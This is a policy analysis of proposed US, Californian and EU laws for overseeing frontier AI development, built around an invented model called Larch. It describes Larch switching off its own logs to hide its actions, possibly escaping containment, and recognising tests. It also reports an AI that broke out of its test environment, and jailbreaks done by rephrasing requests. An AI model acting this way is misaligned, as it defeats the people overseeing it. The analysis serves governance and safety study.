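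In the example, Larch switched off its own log in six of 2,000 trials. The company may not have to report this as a critical safety incident. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The company therefore has nothing to report if the trials were designed to tempt Larch into hiding its actions, but it would probably have to report the same behavior within 72 hours if it happened during ordinary work. The exception for tests makes sense, because companies might run fewer probing tests if each discovery counted as an incident.

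Except in an emergency, the IVO can only recommend changes. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. The bill has no express penalty for a company that honestly reports that it will do very little, though the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

Suppose the IVO goes further and determines that Larch fails the bill's safety standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too pressing. The table counts days from the IVO's determination and assumes that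 the Secretary skips the notice and acts on day 5.

| Day | Step | If nobody takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Last day for the IVO to refer Larch | The IVO risks its license, but Larch keeps working |
| 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order | Larch keeps working, since the Secretary has no deadline |
| 15 | Last day for the company to request a hearing | The Secretary may issue a final order without one |
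| 45 | Last day for the Secretary to rule after the hearing | The final order has to wait, but the provisional order still lapses on day 50 |
| 50 | Last day for a final order | Larch starts work again |
| 138 | A final order issued on day 48 lapses | Larch starts work again unless the Secretary renews the order |

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the company asks for a hearing, the order lapses seven days after the Secretary rules, if that comes sooner, so the Secretary has at most a week after the ruling to issue a final order. Once the provisional order lapses, the Secretary can't issue a final order, and can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different. A Secretary who misses the deadline therefore loses the power to stop Larch, even though it is still just as dangerous. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number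 of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

These deadlines protect the company, which can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until there is a final order. In the meantime, it can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. It can also ask for a hearing before the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must expedite the case. The order normally stays in force while the case is pending, and the court may set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under that test, judges can examine the Secretary's reasoning without deciding for themselves how likely Larch is to escape.

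Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also applies to modified versions of the model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Larch's owner couldn't evade the order by slightly altering Larch or by training a replacement on its past work. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation per day. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so it might be willing to pay. Anyone who willfully violates an order also faces up to ten years in prison, which would be harder to ignore.

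The final decision to stop Larch belongs to the Secretary, a politician who serves the president, rather than to an expert body. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order also requires a technical assessment that applies them. The bill's expert panels advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking IVO licenses but have no role in judging models. This arrangement does little to solve the commitment problem described in the previous section, because a president who opposed slowing down could appoint a Secretary who never issued an order, however many referrals arrived.

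### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO has to judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July bill defines these as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause, the model passes when

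*B* > *pL*.

An assessor can't apply this standard with technical expertise alone, because it also has to decide what a life is worth. Suppose an IVO expects Larch to produce $300 billion in benefits, values a life at $10 million and accepts the estimate that Larch has a 1 in 200 chance of escaping. If it thinks an escape would kill 5 million people, the expected loss is 5 million × $10 million ÷ 200, or $250 billion, so Larch passes. A second IVO that values a life at $13 million but agrees on everything else gets an expected loss of $325 billion, so Larch fails. Under the fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 from the first section, Larch fails by a factor of five regardless of how much a life is worth.

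The IVO must also decide whose benefits count. The bill doesn't specify whether shareholders' profits count as much as a cure for a disease, or whether benefits to Americans can outweigh a risk to people elsewhere. Under the formula, one chance in a thousand of killing a million people is equal to the certain loss of a thousand, but an assessor who dislikes gambling with many lives might count the first as worse. Technical knowledge gives no special qualification for making these kinds of judgment, as Dahl argued about nuclear strategists.

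A more serious problem is that the standard permits more risk as models become more valuable. The highest probability it allows is *B*/*L*, which doubles whenever the anticipated benefits double. Suppose a superintelligence promises $100 trillion in benefits and the worst outcome is the death of 8 billion people, again valued at $10 million each. The loss would be $80 quadrillion, so the system would pass with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. If its developer could persuade the IVO that the benefits would be $200 trillion, it would pass with a 1 in 500 chance. Larger possible losses lower the allowed probability, but *L* can't grow beyond the loss of everyone's life, while estimates of the benefits have no such limit.

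The standard also doesn't require the IVO to compare building a system now with waiting. So the system in the previous section that people couldn't switch off would pass, even though waiting a year was worth nearly twice as much as building it immediately.

There is a reasonable case for weighing benefits against risk, since a fixed limit ignores what people lose when a regulator refuses a useful model. Regulators accept more dangerous side effects from a cancer drug than from a cold remedy, and it would be strange to hold a model that could end malaria to the same limit as one that writes advertisements. But nobody could opt out of the risk from a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse a drug. Regulators would also have to rely largely on guesswork about a superintelligence's benefits and risks, which clinical trials measure for drugs.

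The bill therefore passes a value judgment from Congress to the Under Secretary and then to a private assessor. To get a license, an IVO submits a plan that sets out its metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments after public comment. Those rules could specify the value of a life and which benefits count, but the bill doesn't require them to. If they don't, both IVOs in the example could be properly licensed, and Larch's developer could choose the one that puts a lower value on a life. The company must publish each assessment report but may redact trade secrets and other sensitive matters, so the public may not see how the IVO did its weighing. If the IVO gets it wrong, the victims can sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

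The standard also affects emergencies, because an IVO must refer a model within 72 hours only if the model both fails the benefit test and poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the first IVO thinks that Larch might escape this month but that its benefits are worth the risk, it has no duty to refer Larch. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order, which doesn't depend on a referral or on any weighing of benefits, but would have to learn of the danger in some other way.

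Congress could fix much of this by writing a maximum probability for the worst outcomes into the statute and letting the regulator weigh benefits only against smaller harms. The bill may omit such a limit because legislators would have to defend the number.

### The revised FRONTIER Act and its two rivals

The clearest change in Trahan's revised bill is that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The other two bills don't override them either. The July version barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside assessment and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this ban targeted. The ban also covered some requirements that developers get approval before releasing a model, so it might have stopped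 a state from licensing models itself.

Supporters of the original wanted a single set of rules. One cosponsor, Scott Peters, praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. The argument for keeping state laws is stronger when the federal regulator has only emergency powers, because a state law may be the only one that still binds the company if the Secretary of Commerce won't act.

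The revised bill still relies on IVOs, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. The July text required federal rules on what a company's framework must cover, but let the company choose its own risk thresholds. Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-leader until the revision, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says talks with him continue.

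Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in which companies need approval before releasing an advanced model (Targeted News Service, 3 December). Private IVOs would do the testing, as in FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice of approving releases. That would be a real change, because no statute now specifies what a company refused by the White House must show to win approval. But approval before release may come too late for a model like Larch, which does its most important work inside the company.

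In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for a law requiring truly independent monitors inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November and then published as a discussion draft, comes closer to that idea than Schiff's own bill does. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, could also limit how fast capabilities grow, a power discussed in the next section.

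*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes the emergency power as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. A company that trained a new generation of models every six months would train three in that time. If each generation did more of the research than the last, the standards could take effect after the most important decisions had been made.

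| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Private IVOs | Private IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who sets the standard? | The company, under federal rules; in the July text, the IVO then weighs benefits against risk | The new regulator | The government |
| Who can stop a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The regulator, by withholding approval | The Secretary of Commerce, by blocking release or by emergency order |
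| What if the regulator does nothing? | The model goes ahead | The company may not release the model | The model goes ahead if it meets the standards in force |

The last row matters most if the regulator is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different framework, which lets a developer release a model if the government's evaluation runs late. It concludes that this kind of limit on release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". SAFE depends on that capacity even more, because the government would do the testing itself. Under MONITOR, companies would have to wait if an evaluation ran late, but they would then press an overworked regulator to approve models it had barely examined.

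In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and no override of stronger state laws. SAFE comes closest to that request. Other proposals would place the power elsewhere or weaken it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That could conflict with the July FRONTIER text, which allows federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Commerce Secretary. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were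 working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft that Anthropic had circulated to be much weaker than FRONTIER.

None of these bills is close to passing. FRONTIER is H.R. 9925 in the House, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), while SAFE is still a draft. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Without waiting for Congress, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

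### Europe's scientific panel

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set up a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects the members for their knowledge of AI, and they must be independent of every company that provides AI models or systems. A 2025 implementing regulation allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Unlike an IVO, the panel doesn't work for the company whose model it is judging.

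The panel's main power is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 90 lets the panel do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it qualifies as a model with "systemic risk" under the law. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER threshold. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

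After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the company and evaluate the model, if necessary through access to its source code. It may appoint members of the panel to do the evaluation. If there is good reason for concern, the Commission may request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making a request, it may hold talks with the company and accept binding commitments instead. A company that refuses a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

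In the first section's terms, the panel can only advise. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate a model after an alert, let alone restrict it, and it can evaluate one without an alert. The panel has no right of its own to enter a company or see its records. It can ask the Commission to request information, but the Commission may decline. Compared with an IVO under the July FRONTIER bill, the panel is more independent but has much less access and no duty to give a warning by a deadline.

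The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there is very little experience to judge whether it would act on the panel's warnings, especially against an American company if the US government objected.

The AI Act also focuses on models that companies place on the EU market. According to a recital, its rules for general-purpose models should not cover a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Larch's owner could argue that this describes Larch. If the owner was right, Larch could finish designing its successor before the Commission had any power to act on an alert.

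## Controlling development inside the companies, and at what speed

Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, finishes training it on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 September if a regulator approves. Until then, thousands of copies of Larch write code, run experiments and plan the training of its successor. If the regulator refuses in September, the public never gets Larch, but the successor may already be running inside the company. The regulator may not know the successor exists, because nobody has applied to release it.

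*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, says that the most advanced systems at the largest companies are not always the ones the public sees. It also describes how an AI system broke out of its test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organization's live systems. No federal agency had advance warning. A check at release would not have prevented the damage, because it happened during the kind of testing that such a check relies on.

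### Where a check could sit

A regulator could step in at four points. It learns more at each one, but it also has less left to prevent.

| Check | What a regulator could observe | What it would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's plan, including its computing power and safety measures | What the model will be able to do |
| During training | The computing power used so far, and tests of unfinished versions | Abilities that later training and added tools will bring out |
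| Before internal use | The finished model, and the work the company has in mind for it | How the model behaves over months of real work |
| Before release | All of this, plus the record of internal use | Any successor that the model has already helped to build |

Stopping is easiest before training, when the company hasn't yet spent billions on the model and politicians are under less pressure to give way. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But reviewers may be unable to tell from a plan whether the model will try to escape. The bill would therefore also have a new federal agency monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, according to the sponsors' summary,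 *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The check before internal use matters most for recursive self-improvement, and SAFE would have government evaluators test models at that stage. But it is hard to say when internal use begins, because a company tests a model by giving it things to do. The system in the Whitesides press release did its damage during a test. A statute would have to specify which tests a developer may run before the check and how well it must isolate the model while running them. Companies also keep retraining their models, so the statute would have to define how much retraining makes a model new enough to need another check.

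A regulator could also watch the research itself. Whitesides's bill would direct the Commerce Department's CAISI to track how well AI systems do AI research on their own. Where developers have testing agreements with the government, federal evaluators could request internal figures, including estimates of how much work the AI completed without human review. These figures would show the speed-up at Larch's developer months before September, but the bill's main provisions don't give anyone new power to slow it. *Designing the DIP*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues more generally that a company can ignore a worrying test result and keep building unless someone has the power to stop it.

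### Limits on the pace of building

Pacing rules apply regardless of any one model's test results. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. The government could temporarily halt all improvement by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. It could instead set minimum shares, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Auditors can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. This would discourage them from using that share for capability work,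 since few would want to give an advance away to their rivals. The government could also let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The remaining design caps the risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors. Lifland and colleagues consider it the best in principle but the hardest to run well. Their example is a limit of 1 percent per month on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent, which few voters would accept if they saw it as an annual figure.

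SAFE would let CAISI limit both how fast capabilities grow and the inputs to development. Limiting capability growth directly addresses what people worry about, but CAISI would need a reliable measure of capability that companies couldn't game. A limit on an input such as computing power is easier to check, but also easier to get around as algorithms improve.

### California's cap and delay

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most detailed attempt to write pacing into law. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of its sponsors (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the bill's two main limits in *Analyzing SB 27*. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. The researchers support the bill and have advised one of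 its sponsors, but also list its weaknesses at length.

Under the first limit, a very large frontier developer may use only a capped share of its computing power for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. A developer counts as very large if it spent more than $1 billion on this work in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The definition has no revenue test, so the company in the previous section that raised billions and sold nothing would have to comply.

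SB 27 also delays a developer's use of its own frontier models for AI research. For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the developer may train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security. The developer may not use it to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve how the company designs and trains frontier models. Customers might therefore get Larch before the company's own researchers could use it for this work. The period restarts whenever the company changes the weights, so a developer that kept retraining Larch could never use it for such research.

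The draft leaves the size of the cap and the length of the delay blank. The cap would slow research immediately, while the delay would matter more once AI did most of the research. If each generation of AI is needed to build the next but must wait 90 days before it can help, a company can get through at most four generations in a year, however fast its AI systems do research. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself, the maximum is 26. Neither wait limits how much each generation can improve on the last.

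Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model just under that threshold to beat the older, larger models that a delay of several months would allow. A company could then use the smaller model for its research without waiting. It could also benefit from outside work, since a startup is allowed to use Larch for AI research from the day it goes on sale, and the results may reach Larch's developer. A percentage cap also lets a company that doubles its stock of chips double its research.

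The state also couldn't easily check compliance. Developers would report each month how they divide their computing power, but each could choose its own method of counting. Independent verification would begin only on 1 October 2028, and until then the regulator couldn't audit anyone. Removing the exemption for smaller models and starting verification at the same time as the cap would fix the two worst problems.

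The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, would revise these limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). From July 2027 it could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the limits could include an absolute ceiling on capabilities. He endorses the bill because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and says that a year ago he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to do so.

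That worry still applies, because an office that changes the cap and the delay every quarter is making the open-ended decision about when to proceed, which Tucker's tests would keep away from an independent agency. Checking a fixed cap and a fixed delay would need only accountants and engineers. The office answers to the governor, so voters know whom to blame, but a governor facing an election and an angry industry could loosen the cap every three months.

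### Bans, and who could lift them

California's package would go further than SB 27 by imposing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). In Congress, the Sanders–Casar bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would start immediately, cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has clear rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

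The permanent ban covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people use "superintelligence" to mean systems that greatly outperform humans, so a ban that starts at matching them would take effect well before that point. An expert board would advise the department, but Congress would already have decided that nobody may build the technology.

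The bill covers recursive self-improvement through a list of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, including inside a company. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason objects that the sponsors themselves said in a press release that today's models can do this, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. This is a fair reading, though some supporters may want exactly that result. The breadth is a problem for them too. If nearly every strong coding model breaks the law, prosecutors will have to choose which developers to charge, which leaves the decision to people with neither the expertise nor a mandate to make it.

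Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement, which might win some Republican votes. It is still an idea, and it would need the definition that the larger bill lacks.

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*). The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Richard Branson and Steve Wozniak.

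Requiring both conditions treats safety and public support as separate questions. If every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still opposed it, the ban would stay. But the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition is met. A legislature that adopted it would have to choose that judge, and the choice could matter more than the wording. A president with the power to declare a consensus, for example, could end the ban just by announcing one. The next section covers what should count as scientific consensus.

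ControlAI wants existing legislatures to ban the development of superintelligence. Its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) asks citizens and campaigners to explain the danger openly to lawmakers, country by country, until national laws impose the ban and an international agreement enforces it. ControlAI contrasts this with efforts to place trusted people in companies and governments, which it considers secretive and undemocratic. The plan leaves the decision whether to build superintelligence with elected representatives, where the earlier sections concluded it belongs. However, it can proceed only as fast as the slowest legislature whose support it needs. *Designing the DIP* describes how to win the ban but gives no procedure for ending it.

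| Limit | Who could lift or loosen it | How |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE's bounds on growth and inputs | Presumably CAISI, which would set them | By revising its own limits |
| SB 27's cap and delay | The Office of Emergency Services, or the state legislature | Quarterly adjustment of the cap, or a new statute |
| Sanders–Casar pause | The new department | By filling its posts and setting clear rules |
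| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress | By passing another law |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public buy-in, with no procedure for establishing either |
| ControlAI's national bans | Each legislature, within any international agreement | By repealing its law |

The Sanders–Casar ban is "permanent" only in that it has no expiry date. A later Congress could repeal it without finding that superintelligence had become any safer. Repeal would need only a simple majority in each house if the president agreed and no senator filibustered.

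### Whether the rules would arrive in time

In November 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of AI models on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If this pace held for *t* months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6).

| Delay | Growth in the time horizon |
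|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's present wait) | 1.1 times |
| 60 to 90 days (the wait Amodei proposes) | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| 180 days (a rulemaking) | 3.1 times |
| 9 months (the delay suggested by Lifland and colleagues) | 5.7 times |
| 18 months (before most of SAFE applies) | 32 times |

METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Five doublings would raise that to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. If this happened during the 18 months an agency spent drafting standards, the models would be very different by the time it finished. SB 27 also leaves 18 months between the start of its computing cap and the start of independent verification.

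This is an extrapolation, and a model with 32 times the time horizon isn't necessarily 32 times as dangerous. Progress could also slow, but even with a doubling time of 7.2 months, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in 18 months. Or progress could speed up. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. The case for acting before the standards are ready holds under any of these assumptions, but the case for acting within weeks depends on the faster ones.

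Even SB 27's start date of 1 April 2027 may be too late, or too early for the legislature to meet. California's session begins in earnest on 4 January, 87 days earlier, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). An ordinary California statute takes effect the following January, so an April start would need an urgency measure and two-thirds of both houses. In *Analyzing SB 27*, one forecaster gives even odds of an AI that does research better than any human by May 2027, and the others expect one later that year. Congress could also undo the state's work. A draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years, according to *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026), which at METR's rate is long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to double ten times.

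One remedy is to write into the statute what happens when a deadline passes. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, development stays frozen until the department has rules. A milder law might impose a 90-day wait before internal use if CAISI misses its deadline for setting a limit, and keep the wait in force until CAISI sets one. Companies would then want the regulator to finish its work, whereas under SAFE they gain from every month of delay. But under a full pause, an administration that wanted development to resume could quickly staff the department and publish lax rules, while opponents of AI in Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department. The 90-day default is less tempting to abuse because ending it would change less.

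Interim powers are another remedy. SAFE's emergency power would start early, but if AI research gets a little faster every week, the danger may never look immediate enough on any one day to use it. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could require pacing now, with little setup. That seems right for a crude rule, such as a temporary order to use all computing power for customers, because an inspector could spot a large training run fairly easily, but too optimistic for a rule that depends on whether research took 28 or 32 percent of a company's computing power. An interim rule should probably be crude and short, with an expiry date so that the legislature must review it.

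Regulators could also use AI to work faster. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on administrative law, which lets legislatures and courts control agencies that know more than they do. Legislatures give an agency a clear principle to follow, and courts check its reasons and procedure even where they can't judge the technical answer. Caputo suggests treating AI systems similarly. An AI system with clear instructions might propose when a model should undergo a full evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. People might need to design the most critical risk thresholds themselves, or at least closely direct the AI systems that do.

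AI tools would help most with reading. A panel with ten staff can't go through the logs of 2,000 long trials of Larch in 30 days, but a model could do so in hours. They would help less with making rules. Suppose a 180-day rulemaking consists of 100 days of analysis and drafting, 60 days of public comment and 20 days for officials to decide. If AI cut the analysis and drafting to 10 days, the process would still take 90 days, during which the time horizon would grow by nearly 80 percent. Cutting the comment period as well would save more time but give the public less say, and Caputo wants people to keep a say in decisions that AI systems help to make.

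A regulator would also have to trust the AI models it uses to check logs. The best ones come from the companies it oversees, and a model trained much as Larch was might share Larch's faults, including a tendency to hide them. The regulator could plant known violations in the logs to see whether the model finds them, and have people read a random sample of the logs it clears. It could also use an older model with a longer track record, though that model may miss what a newer one has learned to hide.

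## What the experts would have to judge, and how they would vote

Suppose a law forbids the developer of Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, from using it for research until a panel of nine experts approves. The panel would have to estimate *p*, the probability that the work causes a catastrophe, and compare it with *p\**, the limit set by the law. The experts would have test results, reports of past incidents and the company's argument that the plan is safe enough.

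### What reaches the panel

Capability tests measure how often a model succeeds at tasks that would matter in a disaster, such as breaking into a computer network. Propensity tests measure what the model tends to do when it has a choice, as in the 2,000 trials in which Larch switched off its log six times. A panel needs both because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, showing that a system can do something is weak evidence of when it will try or how reliably it will succeed.

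Incident reports describe real use, which tests can only imitate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's SB 53, mentions models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Singer and colleagues hope that laws like SB 53 will ease an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in a bad policy and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. But incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, and a company that rarely looks for incidents will have few to report.

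The company makes its argument in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition of one as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. The document is supposed to be kept up to date from the start of a system's development until the system goes out of service. A case written only once for Larch would be out of date after the next round of training.

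The company might argue in its safety case that Larch will escape only if it is able to, it tries, and the safeguards fail. If the company puts each of these at 1 in 10, it can multiply them to get a total risk of 1 in 1,000. But multiplying works only if each probability is estimated assuming the earlier conditions are met, and a model able to escape would probably be better at defeating safeguards. If Larch had a 1 in 10 chance of being able to escape, but would then have an even chance of trying and, if it tried, an even chance of beating the safeguards, the risk would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 40. Reviewers can catch a mistake like this without knowing Larch's true risk, which may be the best reason to demand a safety case.

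### What tests leave open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, finds that current assessments of what models can do and how they tend to behave are unreliable. Benchmark scores don't reliably predict behavior in real use, and testers can't anticipate every way a model may later fail. For example, researchers got around safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Tests may also leave out the tools and permissions a model will have once deployed, so Larch might behave well in a sealed test but badly once it has passwords to the company's servers.

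Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly, according to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Suppose the panel initially sees a 10 percent chance that Larch would try to escape given a good opportunity, and a well-behaved Larch always passes the test. If a badly behaved Larch would pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the panel's estimate to about 1 percent. If a badly behaved Larch would usually recognize the test, and so pass 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 8 percent. The panel may have no way of knowing how often a badly behaved Larch would pass.

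Larch may have stayed inside its test environment because it couldn't find the security flaw that would have let it out, which is little evidence that a more capable successor won't find it. The developer can test the successor too, but if that model is able to escape, it could do so during the test. Otherwise, the developer has to extrapolate from weaker models and assume that nothing important changes as capabilities grow.

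Tests are still much better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. The experts would have enough reason to refuse Larch if it clearly escaped once, but they might not have enough to approve it even after a thousand clean runs.

### How far experts disagree

When tests can't settle a question, the panel has to rely on judgment, and experts' judgments differ widely. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 percent, and Amodei saw a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates don't all describe the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and includes lesser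 disasters for others, and that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Several surveys have polled larger groups. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes and defends a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey from the summer of 2024. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of existential risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The newest forecasts, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a standing panel polled in May and June 2026.

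| Survey | Experts who answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | About 4% | The one thing about AI that worries you most | 3% named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 | 10% | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% agreed |
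| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 | 20% of tracked invitations | Chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 of them |
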